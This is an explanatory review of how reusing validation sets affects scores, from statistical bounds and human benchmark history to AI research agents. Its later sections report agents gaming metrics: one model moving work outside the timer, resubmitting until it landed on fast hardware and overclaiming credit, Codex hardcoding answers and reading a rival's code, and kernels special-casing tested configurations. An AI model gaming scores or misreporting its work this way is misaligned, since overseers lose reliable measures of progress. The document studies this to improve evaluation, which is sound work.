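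Repeating a run takes more compute when the model is bigger. *Anytime Training* reports three seeds per optimizer at 125 million parameters, where the gaps between its method and the rivals, 0.018 and 0.032, were several times the noise. At 772 million parameters, a single run could take 120,000 steps, and the paper calls repeating every configuration prohibitively expensive. When the number of chips is fixed, the 168 runs that confirm one gain of 0.0005 also take the place of 168 other experiments.

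Enough reruns can average out seed noise, and anyone who has measured the spread between runs can calculate beforehand how many are needed. Reruns don't correct errors that all the runs share. All 84 runs of a recipe use the same validation text, the same scoring program and the same size of model. If the agent has fitted its choices to that text or exploited a flaw in the scoring program, the 84 scores will agree closely and still be wrong.

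## Does reusing one validation set make its scores unreliable?

When an agent scores many candidates on one validation set, the possible error in their scores depends mostly on whether the agent chose the candidates before seeing any scores.

### Candidates chosen in advance

The theory is simplest for a classifier, a model that sorts examples into categories, with accuracy (the share it gets right) as the score. Its true accuracy is what it would reach on an unlimited supply of fresh examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits the chance that accuracy measured on n independent examples is off by more than ε:

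chance of an error above ε ≤ 2 × exp(−2ε²n)

With k models, the chance that at least one of them is off by that much is at most k times as large, a step known as the union bound. Setting 2k × exp(−2ε²n) equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives:

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, all k measured accuracies lie within ε of the true ones. For 1,000 models, 5,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05, ε is √(ln(40,000) / 10,000), or about 3.3 percentage points. It would be 1.9 points for a single model and 4.2 for a million. Reuse of this kind widens the margin very little, because ε depends on k only through a logarithm.

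### Candidates that depend on earlier scores

The formula assumes that nobody used the validation examples to choose the models. A research agent breaks this assumption as soon as it reads a score and decides what to try next. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that shows how bad this can get. The hidden labels are all yes or no, and the attacker needs no machine learning:

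1. Write k lists of random answers.
2. Submit each list and read its score.
3. Discard every list that scored below one half.
4. For each example, take the majority answer among the remaining lists.

Each remaining list does slightly better than chance on these examples, purely by luck. With 5,000 examples, the average one gets about 50.6% right. The majority vote combines these small advantages, so if the attacker started with 1,000 lists, the final list gets about 60% right on these examples but 50% on fresh ones. That ten-point error is about three times the margin calculated above. The formula holds for the 1,000 random lists, but it doesn't cover the final list because the attacker used their scores to build it.

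The bias from this attack grows like √(k/n), whereas for models chosen in advance the error grows only like √(log k / n). One way to see the difference is to count the models the union bound has to cover, which is every model the agent might have tried, including those it would have tried if the scores had been different. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) points out that accuracy on n examples can take n + 1 values, so someone who reacts to each score could end up at any of (n + 1)^(k−1) models after k rounds. For 1,000 rounds on 5,000 examples, that number has about 3,700 digits, and the formula gives a margin of 92 points, which is too wide to be useful.

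### Revealing less about the validation set

If the trouble comes from what the scores give away, one remedy is to give away less. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a "reusable holdout", a program called Thresholdout that stands between the analyst and the validation set. The analyst can use the training data freely. Each check then works like this:

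1. The program computes the model's score on the training data and on the validation set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as 0.04, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the validation score with some random noise added, and deducts one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

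The threshold also includes some random noise. Adding noise is a technique from differential privacy, a set of methods for limiting how much any single example can affect an output. If no single example has much effect on the answers, the analyst can't fit a model to the quirks of particular examples. The number of checks can be exponential in n, as long as the analyst overfits fewer than roughly n² times.

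Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on pure noise. They generated 10,000 training and 10,000 validation examples with random attributes and coin-flip labels, and selected attributes that seemed to correlate with the label in both sets. A classifier built from 500 of them scored over 63% on an ordinary validation set, though its true accuracy was 50%. Thresholdout prevented this, and the accuracy it reported was off by at most about 0.04, the threshold used. In practice, a large network can memorise its training data and score almost perfectly on it, so nearly every check would use up budget, but Dwork and colleagues note that the method also works with an estimate from another source in place of the training score.

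The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's own remedy, suits a contest or a keep-or-revert loop better. It reports a score only when there is a clear improvement:

1. Store the best loss so far.
2. Compute the new model's loss on the validation set.
3. If it beats the stored loss by more than a set margin, store and report the new value, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
4. Otherwise, report the old value again.

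Suppose the best loss so far is 0.30 and the margin is 0.01. A model with a loss of 0.295 is reported as 0.30, and one with a loss of 0.284 is reported as 0.28. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the reported best can improve at most about 100 times, however many models people submit. The full history of answers is therefore short, which limits how many different models those answers could have led to. Going from a thousand submissions to a million raises the worst-case error by about a quarter, whereas an error that grew with the square root of the number of submissions would rise 32-fold.

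Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically by comparing the two models example by example. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the scoring method used by the contest platform Kaggle became strongly biased, while the Ladder's score stayed within the range expected by chance. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest, the two methods produced nearly the same ranking. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting on small samples. Karpathy's autoresearch resembles a Ladder without the margin, and its agent sees the exact loss every time.

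### The human record

Most researchers never adopted these safeguards, and for years they compared thousands of models on the same few data sets. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested how this reuse had affected two of the best-known data sets, CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000. They collected new test images, 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran old and new models on them.

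Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But if researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, since they had been through the most tuning. In fact they tended to lose the least:

| Data set | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | cuda-convnet | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
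| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The models ranked in nearly the same order on the old and new images. Across all the models, each one-point gain on the old images corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images. For example, PNASNet beat AlexNet by 26.4 points on the old ImageNet images and by 28.2 on the new ones.

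Recht and colleagues blame the drop mainly on slightly harder images. When they built other versions of the ImageNet set from pictures that crowd workers had more readily matched to the class, the average change in accuracy ranged from −3.2 to +2.1 points. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found a statistical bias in how Recht's team had matched the difficulty of the new pictures to that of the old ones. After they corrected it, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

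Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by the same amount. AlexNet is evidence against this, because it lost 12.5 points on their new test set even though the 2012 images may have had no influence on it. Arora and Zhang (2021) point out in *Rip van Winkle's Razor* that its designers developed it on the 2010 edition of the contest data.

Kaggle offers a cleaner test, because it splits each contest's test data into two parts, usually at random. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy, which had up to 35,247 submissions each.

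In most of these contests, the average gap between public and private accuracy was within two points, and it was negative about as often as positive, as chance would produce. Five contests had larger gaps. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random. The other four had very little data in the public or private set, such as a public set of 90 examples or recordings from only seven people. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the gaps were typically below one point. But gaps were still often larger than chance alone would explain, especially near the top, so some mild overfitting probably occurred. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against it.

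Rankings are less reliable than scores. In a contest to detect the Higgs boson, with close to 2,000 participants, the team that led the public ranking finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. Roelofs and colleagues left rank changes out of their study because, when many contestants have nearly equal scores, chance alone can move a team several places.

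### Why people overfit so little

Researchers rarely behave like Blum and Hardt's attacker. Someone who uses the validation set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one is in effect using their Ladder algorithm.

Researchers also build models that resemble one another. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that on 85% of images, both models were right or both were wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, the figure would have been 62%. When two models fail on the same images, their scores tend to be off by similar amounts, so testing both adds little risk. Taking this similarity into account lets researchers safely test about four times as many models. The gain is modest because the ordinary bound already allows 257,397 models on 50,000 images with each score's error within one point. That calculation also assumes the models were chosen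 in advance.

Overfitting to a reused validation set is also harder when there are more classes. A random guess among 1,000 classes is nearly always wrong, so you learn very little about the labels from its score. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, proved that the number of submissions needed to reach a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of classes. Their best attack on ImageNet started from a good model's predictions and inflated the score by only about 3 points after 5,000 submissions. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) later determined how much overfitting is possible in this setting. Arora and Zhang object that the proof uses an unnatural distribution of data, which leaves its relevance to ImageNet unclear.

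Arora and Zhang's own explanation goes back to counting models. They imagine an expert who knows everything about the field up to the creation of the test set but nothing later, and ask how many bits it would take to tell this expert how to reproduce a new model. If 426 bits are enough, at most 2^426 models could have come up, however many experiments the researchers ran. The natural logarithm of 2^426 is only about 295, so with 50,000 images the formula above gives a margin of 5.5 points.

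The 426 bits are Arora and Zhang's estimate for ResNet-152, assuming that the expert already knows AlexNet. ResNet-152's measured top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the model's five best guesses, is 4.49%, and a sharper version of the formula gives an upper limit of 7.39% for the true error. If the expert doesn't know AlexNet, the description takes 729 bits and the limit rises to 8.49%. Both limits are useful, even though researchers chose the model after years of looking at scores. This explanation is therefore the most convincing one, and Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, have since found support for it in experiments with AI research agents.

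### Where reuse does harm

Reusing a validation set is riskier when the set is small. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that a selection score needs low variance at least as much as it needs to be right on average. If the score is two points too high for every candidate, the best one still ranks first, but if it varies at random, a worse candidate can win by luck. In their experiments on artificial data, the validation score kept improving while performance on fresh data got worse. Their evidence from real data was weaker.

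Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often this happens with real data. They reanalysed seven large collections of runs in which a program had searched for good settings for a learning algorithm. Their measure compares the final choice with the best of the settings that had led the search at some point:

relative overtuning = (final test error − lowest test error among the leaders) / (first test error − lowest test error among the leaders)

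If the error starts at 20%, falls to 15% and ends at 16%, the search has lost a fifth of its possible gain, so the value is 0.2. A value above 1 means the search ended with a higher error than it started with. About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning and 70% stayed below 0.1, but about 10% were above 1. These figures exclude the 38.5% of runs in which tuning had barely helped.

As theory predicts, the harm was concentrated in searches with little validation data. In one collection, some data sets had only 500 examples, and the simplest scheme kept 100 of them for validation. After 500 tries on 100 examples, the formula for models chosen in advance already allows errors of 22 points. Data sets ten times as large had about half the odds of overtuning. Cross-validation, which averages the score over several splits of the data, also lowered the odds. Longer searches raised them, though the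 effect levelled off. When overtuning did occur, it was smaller in searches scored by log loss, the kind of loss language models use, than in those scored by accuracy.

Language models usually have far more validation text than this, but tokens from the same document depend on one another, so a million tokens from 500 documents carry much less information than a million independent examples. The loss on a single token also has no upper limit, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly.

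The human record also consists mostly of large gains. If two models agree on 85% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, their accuracy must differ by about 0.35 points for the gap to exceed two standard errors. PNASNet leads AlexNet by 26 points, so an overfit of one point would hardly change the gap. But an overfit of that size could cancel all the gains of an agent that collects improvements of a tenth of a point. Neither Recht's new test sets nor the Kaggle comparison was precise enough to show whether gains that small are real.

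## Do AI research agents overfit their validation sets?

Research agents put more strain on a validation set than people do because they try hundreds of candidates in a few days and, in many systems, compute their own scores. Agents built in 2025 lost a good deal of performance as a result. Later experiments traced most of the loss to unreliable scoring. When agents have seen only their scores on a large, fixed validation set, their final validation scores have been within about two points of their held-out results. The individual changes they accept along the way are less trustworthy than the final model.

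### Medals lost at the last step

The clearest evidence of harm comes from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from 75 past Kaggle contests. An agent earns a medal if its submission to a contest would have ranked high enough among the human entries. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) ran agents on 22 of the contests, with 24 hours and one GPU per attempt.

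They describe an agent as a search over a tree of solutions, in which each node is a complete program that trains a model. One round works like this:

1. A search rule picks a node. A greedy rule always takes the one with the best score, while other rules sometimes return to a weaker one.
2. A language model rewrites that program. It may fix a bug, make one improvement or merge two programs.
3. The new program scores itself by cross-validation, using five splits of the training data.
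4. The program joins the tree with that score.

When time runs out, the agent submits the program with the highest validation score. Better instructions for the rewriting step and a better search rule raised the share of attempts that won a medal from 39.6% to 47.7%.

Toledo and colleagues then calculated that the agents' medal rate would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher, depending on the search rule, if each agent had submitted the program in its tree with the best test score. (The paper writes "%" but specifies an absolute scale, so an agent at 47% would have reached at least 56%.) The agents therefore lost at least as much by choosing the wrong program to submit as they had gained from better search. With two of the search rules, the whole loss came from the final choice, because agents that used test scores throughout the search did no better than agents that used them only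 to pick the submission.

The 9 to 13 points probably overstate what a better choice could have recovered, since the best of many test scores is partly luck. Huang and Xiao (2026) measured this effect in *Compiled Agency*, where agents write programs that play computer games. The best version an agent wrote seemed to beat the one it submitted by 0.05 on their scoring scale. When they chose the best version using half of the test levels and scored it on the other half, the typical gain fell to 0.01.

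The trend over time is stronger evidence of overfitting. The medal rate kept rising all day when judged by the agents' own scores, but it levelled off and then dipped slightly when judged by test scores. When Toledo and colleagues extended the runs to 90 hours, the extra computing time eventually made the submissions worse. One tree-search agent's results started to fall after about 50 hours, and a greedy agent's medal rate peaked at about 53% before it declined too.

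### Bad measurement or memorised data?

Eight months later, many of the same researchers revised this diagnosis in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). They suspected that the agents had hardly fitted their programs to the validation data. In the older design, each program drew its own splits of the data and reported its own score, so two programs' scores could be based on different examples or computed by faulty code. One kind of bug gave a program a perfect validation score whatever the data, and no correctly scored program could then beat it.

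Their new agent divides the labelled data once, before the search starts. It trains on 80%, uses 10% to score candidates during the search, and keeps the last 10% for choosing the final submission. The agents never see the labels in the two smaller parts, and a separate program does all the scoring. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared the two designs on 30 contests by percentile rank, which is roughly the share of human entries that a submission would beat:

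| How candidates get their scores | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each program scores itself | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Separate program, fixed hidden split | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With self-scoring, two more days of computing brought no improvement. With the fixed split the agents kept getting better, although they had given up a fifth of their training data. The differences are several times the standard errors of about 4 points. (The paper's text gives the benefit as 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, slightly less than the table implies.)

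A fixed split makes candidates easier to compare because an unusually easy or hard set of examples affects them all. Suppose two programs are each right about 80% of the time and each is scored on 1,000 examples. The gap between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 points if the examples are different for each program. This falls to 1.0 point if the examples are the same and, on 100 of them, one program is right and the other is wrong.

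Choosing the submission on the untouched 10% instead of the 10% that guided the search made only a marginal difference, and test results kept rising with either choice. If the agents had been overfitting the 10% that guided the search, the untouched 10% should have given clearly better results, so this is good evidence against memorisation over 72 hours of search. The new design removed lucky splits and faulty scoring code together, so it is unclear how much of the old loss came from each. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also warn that true overfitting may still appear when agents get more compute.

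### Can 32 tokens carry the recipe?

Arora and Zhang's explanation for the human record was that a model doesn't overfit much if a short description is enough to reproduce it. Nobody can wipe a researcher's memory to test this, but anyone can start a fresh copy of an agent. Bertran and colleagues built their first test on this difference, using a Claude Opus model in every role:

1. An explorer agent edits a training program and asks for its validation score, up to several hundred times. It never sees the validation examples themselves.
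2. Whenever the best score improves, a compressor agent reads the explorer's logs and writes a summary of at most 32 tokens.
3. A fresh reproducer agent receives the summary and the training data. It has no access to the validation data, the explorer's code or the logs. It writes its own program and trains a model.
4. The experimenters compare the validation scores of the two models.

The explorer could pass what it learned about quirks of the validation examples to the reproducer only through those 32 tokens. The summaries look like shorthand. A 64-token summary for classifying the sentiment of film reviews names little besides a pretrained model, an optimizer, a learning rate and a batch size.

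The eight data sets covered tables, images, text, image generation and human preferences. The reproducer matched the explorer at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Reproducers given an empty summary got only about as far as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries did convey information. In one language-modelling run, the explorer had made about 30 non-standard choices. The reproducer still achieved the result with a 16-token summary but fell far short with an 8-token one, which had no room for details such as the batch size.

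A "match" here means that the reproducer's score was at most 5% worse than the explorer's in relative terms, which is generous. The published run of Karpathy's autoresearch lowered the loss by 2.8%, so a reproducer that lost that entire gain would still count as a match by this standard. The explorers' validation and held-out scores stayed close on all eight data sets, which is better evidence against overfitting.

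Thirty-two tokens also don't provide a mathematical guarantee against overfitting. With a vocabulary of 100,000, they can carry about 530 bits, more than the 426 that Arora and Zhang estimated for ResNet-152. On 5,000 validation examples, the earlier formula then allows an error of nearly 20 points. The real margin must be much smaller because most strings of 32 tokens aren't sensible training recipes, but Bertran and colleagues leave open how to calculate it.

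### Telling the agent only "better" or "not better"

In their second test, the explorer agent learns only whether each new model beat the previous best, as in a Ladder that never reveals a score. On all eight data sets, agents with this one bit of feedback did as well on held-out data as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. The agents seem to have mostly chosen between quite different ideas, whose effects were large enough that the exact scores didn't matter.

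One-bit feedback does yield a usable guarantee, because the possible histories are few enough to count. Bertran and colleagues allowed at most 50 attempts and stopped a run after seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, since there is nothing to beat. For the model that made the seventh improvement, everything the agent had learned from the validation set is therefore which six of the other 49 attempts had improved the score. There are about 14 million ways to pick six out of 49. Writing N for the number of possible histories, and sharing a 5% chance of error among the seven checkpoints, the earlier formula becomes:

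ε = √( ln(2 × 7 × N / 0.05) / (2n) )

With 5,000 validation examples, the error bound ε is 2.4 points for the first model (N = 1) and 4.7 points for the seventh (N ≈ 14 million). If the agent had seen exact scores for 50 rounds, the same worst-case counting would give an ε of 20.5 points. For the five classification tasks and their actual validation sets, a formula that is tighter when accuracy is far from 50% gives margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. The gaps between validation and held-out accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

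### Making agents overfit on purpose

Bertran and colleagues tested whether their method could detect overfitting by deliberately causing it. They told the explorers to maximise validation accuracy at all costs and let them open the validation files. For several tasks, they also shrank the validation set (from 5,000 images to 200 for CIFAR-10) or added wrong labels.

At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. The agents had usually trained on the validation examples, either by mixing them into the training data or by fine-tuning on them at the end. When fresh agents tried to reproduce these results from summaries of up to 128 tokens, they fell more than 5% short at all 38 checkpoints. They also fell short at 6 of the other 64 checkpoints, which were false alarms.

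The perfect detection rate is not very surprising, because a reproducer that only reaches the explorer's true level will fall more than 5% short of the reported score whenever that score is inflated by more than 10%. The check catches gross overfitting with one more training run and no additional data, but it would miss an inflation of one or two percent.

### A good final model with false steps behind it

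All these tests judge the model an agent ends up with. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, instead looked at each change that an agent accepted on the way. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies types of forest cover. Each run lasted 200 rounds and reused one validation set throughout. Sun and colleagues then compared every accepted change with the version it replaced on 50,000 held-out examples, and called it false if it had brought no improvement. They ran each acceptance rule 30 times. With 2,000 validation examples the results were:

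| Rule for accepting a change | False changes, out of all accepted | Final true gain (points) | Overstatement by the validation set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best of the eight if it beats the current program | 75 of about 390 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Require each change to pass a 5% significance test | 4 of about 190 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| Share the 5% equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons | 0 of about 40 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
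| REUSE, the method Sun and colleagues propose | 0 of about 96 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

With the simplest rule, which is close to what autoresearch does, nearly one accepted change in five was worthless. Yet the final program was as good as any, and its validation score was less than half a point too high, which fits the small gaps Bertran and colleagues found. The worthless changes do little harm if you only want a better model, but they matter if you want to know which techniques work or plan to carry the accepted changes over to a larger model. Raising the validation set to 10,000 examples cut the overstatement to 0.15 points but hardly reduced the number of worthless changes, which was still 71.

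REUSE shows the agent only which candidate, if any, won a round. It then counts every sequence of decisions that could have led to the current comparison and divides the 5% error allowance among them. Under its assumptions, the chance that a run accepts any false change is at most 5%.

This certainty makes the method less able to detect small gains. In the first round, with eight candidates, the error allowance for one comparison is about 0.0016. By round 100, after three accepted changes, it is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. If the old and new programs disagree on a tenth of the examples at that point, the paper's formula for the smallest detectable gain implies that the new one must be about 6 points better to pass reliably on 2,000 examples, and 2.7 points better on 10,000. REUSE did well on the forest data because a few large early steps brought most of the gain. An agent that improves by tenths of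 a point at a time would need over a million validation examples by round 100, even if the two programs disagreed on only 2% of them. Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a single data set with a weak model making the proposals, so how well it would work with a strong agent is unknown.

### Swapping in a fresh validation panel

Huang and Xiao's game-playing task gives the most direct evidence that stale validation data can mislead an agent. Their agents write a program that plays a dungeon game without further help from a language model. The agents test the program on levels they choose, and a hidden exam of 80 other levels decides the score. The scores agents measured during development were too low about as often as they were too high. But in 65 of the 91 sessions that the agent ended itself, its last check used only levels it had already tested on. In 18 of the 21 cases where agents stated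 a final success rate, it was higher than the exam result.

Huang and Xiao then paused sessions partway and continued each one in two copies. One copy kept the panel of validation levels it had been reusing, and the other received a fresh panel of the same kind. The agents weren't told which panel they had. With Claude Fable 5, the copy with fresh levels produced the better program in all nine completed pairs, by an average of 12.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 20.1).

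Huang and Xiao started twelve pairs, but three never finished. If all three had gone the other way, the result would be nine wins out of twelve, which would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Two other models showed no significant difference, Claude Opus 5 in twelve pairs and Sonnet 5 in eight. Opus 5's programs were already clearing nearly every level when the sessions split, and some copies of Sonnet 5 never used the validation panel. Huang and Xiao therefore claim only that fresh levels help when there is room to improve and the agent uses them.

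An agent in this game can learn far more from a validation level than its score. It can watch how its program fails and write a rule for that situation, and the game then plays out identically the next time. Agents can't do this in language model research with a frozen scoring program, so a 12-point effect there would be surprising. The experiment still isolates the cause, because only the evidence the agent saw changed.

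### Conditions behind the reassuring results

Bertran and colleagues used 5,000 to 50,000 validation examples, or 5 million tokens of text. Many practical problems have only a few hundred labelled examples, which makes the margins of error much wider.

Longer searches also weaken the guarantee. Karpathy's two-day run had 700 experiments and 20 improvements, compared with 50 experiments and seven improvements in the one-bit test. If an agent with one-bit feedback ran a search as long as Karpathy's on a classification task, the formula would give a margin of 9.6 points with 5,000 examples and 3.0 points with 50,000. The real error would probably be much smaller, as it was in the shorter runs, but experiments of that length would be needed to confirm this.

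Access to the validation examples seems to matter more than either. In three of the eight stress-test tasks, including the language model with 5 million validation tokens, the experimenters changed only the instructions and the access, and the agents still trained on the validation data. Instructions can also reduce overfitting. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), a study of software that processes Quran recitations, agents stopped memorising answers outright after a paragraph about a held-out split was added to their instructions. Hiding the validation files is still safer than relying on instructions, and it takes very little effort.

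No way of splitting the data prevents a language model from using what it learned before the search began. Winning solutions to many Kaggle contests are public, so an agent may be recalling one when it appears to discover it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that a longer search could simply give the agent more chances to remember. A model built from a recalled solution is good, and its validation and test scores agree, but its score is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a new problem.

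The problem is worse if the test answers were in the training data of a model that the agent uses. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their agent on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks from recent research, it beat the best published result on 11. They read the code and found only six of those 11 results free of problems. On a programming task, for instance, the agent had built on a pretrained coding model whose training data probably included the test problems or similar ones. Validation and test scores can both be inflated in such a case, so comparing them does not reveal the problem.

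This also complicates the 32-token result. Unlike Arora and Zhang's imagined expert, a current language model was trained on years of papers reporting which recipes scored well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so a short summary can draw on what other researchers learned by reusing the same images. The summary's length measures only what leaked during the agent's own search, not what had already leaked into the field. One of the eight data sets avoids this problem because the experimenters generated its gene-expression data artificially. On that data set, the reproducers matched the explorer at all four checkpoints. Bertran and colleagues suggest a broader check using data collected after the model's training ended.

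## Do agents raise the score without improving the model?

Enough validation data nearly eliminates overfitting, but more data may not help expose specification gaming, in which an agent raises the score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. For example, if an agent does part of the training before the timer starts, its time will look better on every rerun.

The line between overfitting and cheating is not always clear. A program that contains a list of the right answers for the validation rows fails on fresh data, just as an overfitted model does, but it is not an honest attempt at the task. An agent's intentions are hard to establish, so people read its code and check whether the gain remains when they change how the score is measured.

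### Faster only on the clock

The CIFAR-10 speedrun is a contest to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy on one GPU in the least time. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each attempted it in five runs, with 100 million tokens per run and no internet access. Fable started from the record recipe, which takes 1.98 seconds. The other two models couldn't improve on it, so the organisers gave them an older recipe that takes 2.59 seconds.

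Fable's best gain was about 22% by the scores that agents saw during their runs. The organisers then read its code, removed what they judged to be gaming and ran the rest 200 times. The remaining code trained in 1.828 seconds, a gain of 7.6%. Gaming doesn't explain the whole difference, because the scoring program timed each solution only 4 to 16 times during the search and used a slightly different setup from the final check.

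The 7.6% came mainly from a good idea. Fable trained first on images shrunk to 24 × 24 pixels, then on 28 × 28, and later at the full 32 × 32. Small images carry less information, so the run needs a slightly longer schedule, but each early step takes much less compute. The trick is common in ImageNet speedruns, but no public CIFAR-10 record had used it. Fable found some form of it in four of its five runs.

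Fable gamed the score in two main ways. It moved preparation work outside the timed part of the run, and it resubmitted essentially the same code until a submission ran on an unusually fast machine. Together these would have brought the time down to 1.726 seconds, a gain of 12.7% instead of 7.6%. All three models tried to change what the clock measured, but Fable did it more often and more cleverly.

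In many cases the gaming began after Fable had finished what it considered the legitimate work. In one run it declared the job complete with about half its tokens left, and the program running the loop replied with its standard message to keep improving. Fable's next idea was to add an untimed pause before each timed run so the chip could cool. Any loop that runs until the budget is gone will keep prompting an agent for improvements after its legitimate ideas run out.

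Fable's notes give an auditor some help. In them, Fable uses the word "genuine" only for changes to the algorithm and the low-level code, and calls the search for fast machines a lottery. But in one final report, Fable credited the run with parts of the recipe that Fable had been given at the start, so an auditor still needs to read the code.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 recorded gains of about 23% on the older recipe. Most of that came from shortening a training schedule that the organisers had deliberately lengthened so that the starting recipe would reliably reach 94%. The gains did not come from gaming the metric, but they were not very informative.

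### Memorising the scored rows

A score based on time offers many loopholes, but an agent can also game a plain accuracy score if it can see which examples it gets wrong. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, the task was to decide which verses of the Quran appear in a noisy transcript of a recitation, and to split the transcript by verse. The score adds up three kinds of error, and an empty program gets 2.0. Claude Code (running Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) each did three runs with the same instructions in a loop like Karpathy's, with at most 30 experiments or one hour per run.

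Both agents arrived at the same general algorithm. Claude Code stopped after 12 or 13 experiments, refused to write special cases for single recordings and described the remaining errors as unwinnable. Codex was only modestly ahead at that point, but it then wrote special cases for the remaining errors, including one that maps a single garbled transcript to its verse. Its final programs each contained 19 to 41 hardcoded verse numbers. The scoring program printed the correct answer after each failure, and the instructions did not forbid using it.

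The researchers then repeated the experiment with a held-out test set. These are the averages over three runs, lower being better:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First study, error on the rows the agent could see | 0.078 | 0.007 |
| First study, hardcoded verse numbers per program | 0 | 19–41 |
| Second study, hardcoded verse numbers per program | 0 | 0 |
| Second study, total error on held-out rows | 0.121 | 0.251 |
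| Second study, held-out error in finding and splitting verses | 0.121 | 0.085 |

Telling the agents about the held-out set was one of four changes. The researchers also split off the test rows, removed the correct answers from the failure reports and isolated each run from the others. One Codex run had used the shared version history to read a rival's unfinished solution. The memorising stopped, but the experiment can't show which change stopped it. Removing the answers and scoring on other rows made memorising useless, so telling the agents about the held-out set probably mattered less.

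Codex still tuned heavily to the rows it could see, and in two of its three runs the held-out error was roughly ten times the visible error. But its core algorithm transferred better than Claude Code's. Its total was worse because one of its programs failed to reject a single recording that wasn't a recitation. The test set had only two such recordings, so the program lost 0.5 points for this mistake.

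Three runs per agent are too few to establish a lasting trait of either system. But the results do show that an agent willing to exploit the score can also do good engineering. The best program from the second study had a held-out error of 0.079, compared with 0.760 for the hand-built software it has since replaced in the product.

### Code that recognises the test

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, looked for the same behaviour in GPU kernels, the low-level routines that do the heavy arithmetic on a graphics chip. Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked on 22 tasks from scientific computing and cryptography. A keep-or-revert loop scored each new kernel on a few configurations, such as particular problem sizes. After 10 to 15 rounds, the study tested the kernel once on a configuration that the search had never used. The models were told to write code that works generally,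 and nobody asked them to cheat.

The search produced 53 kernels that measured at least 5% faster than the starting one, but 16 of these gains did not carry over to the held-out configuration. In a typical case, every measured configuration of a cryptographic task had a parameter equal to 2. Opus 4.7's kernel checked whether the parameter was 2 and, if so, took a highly tuned path. It was 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations and 10% slower when the parameter was 3. The task description banned building such values into the code in advance, but the kernel did not break this rule because it read the value while running and branched on it.

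Gallego read the code behind all sixteen failures:

| What went wrong | Wins affected |
|---|---|
| Tuned for the measured configurations, correct but slow elsewhere | 9 |
| Tuned for the measured configurations, wrong answers elsewhere | 2 |
| Strategy overfitted to the measured data, without any check for the test | 3 |
| Real improvement, but the held-out case was already as fast as the chip allows | 2 |

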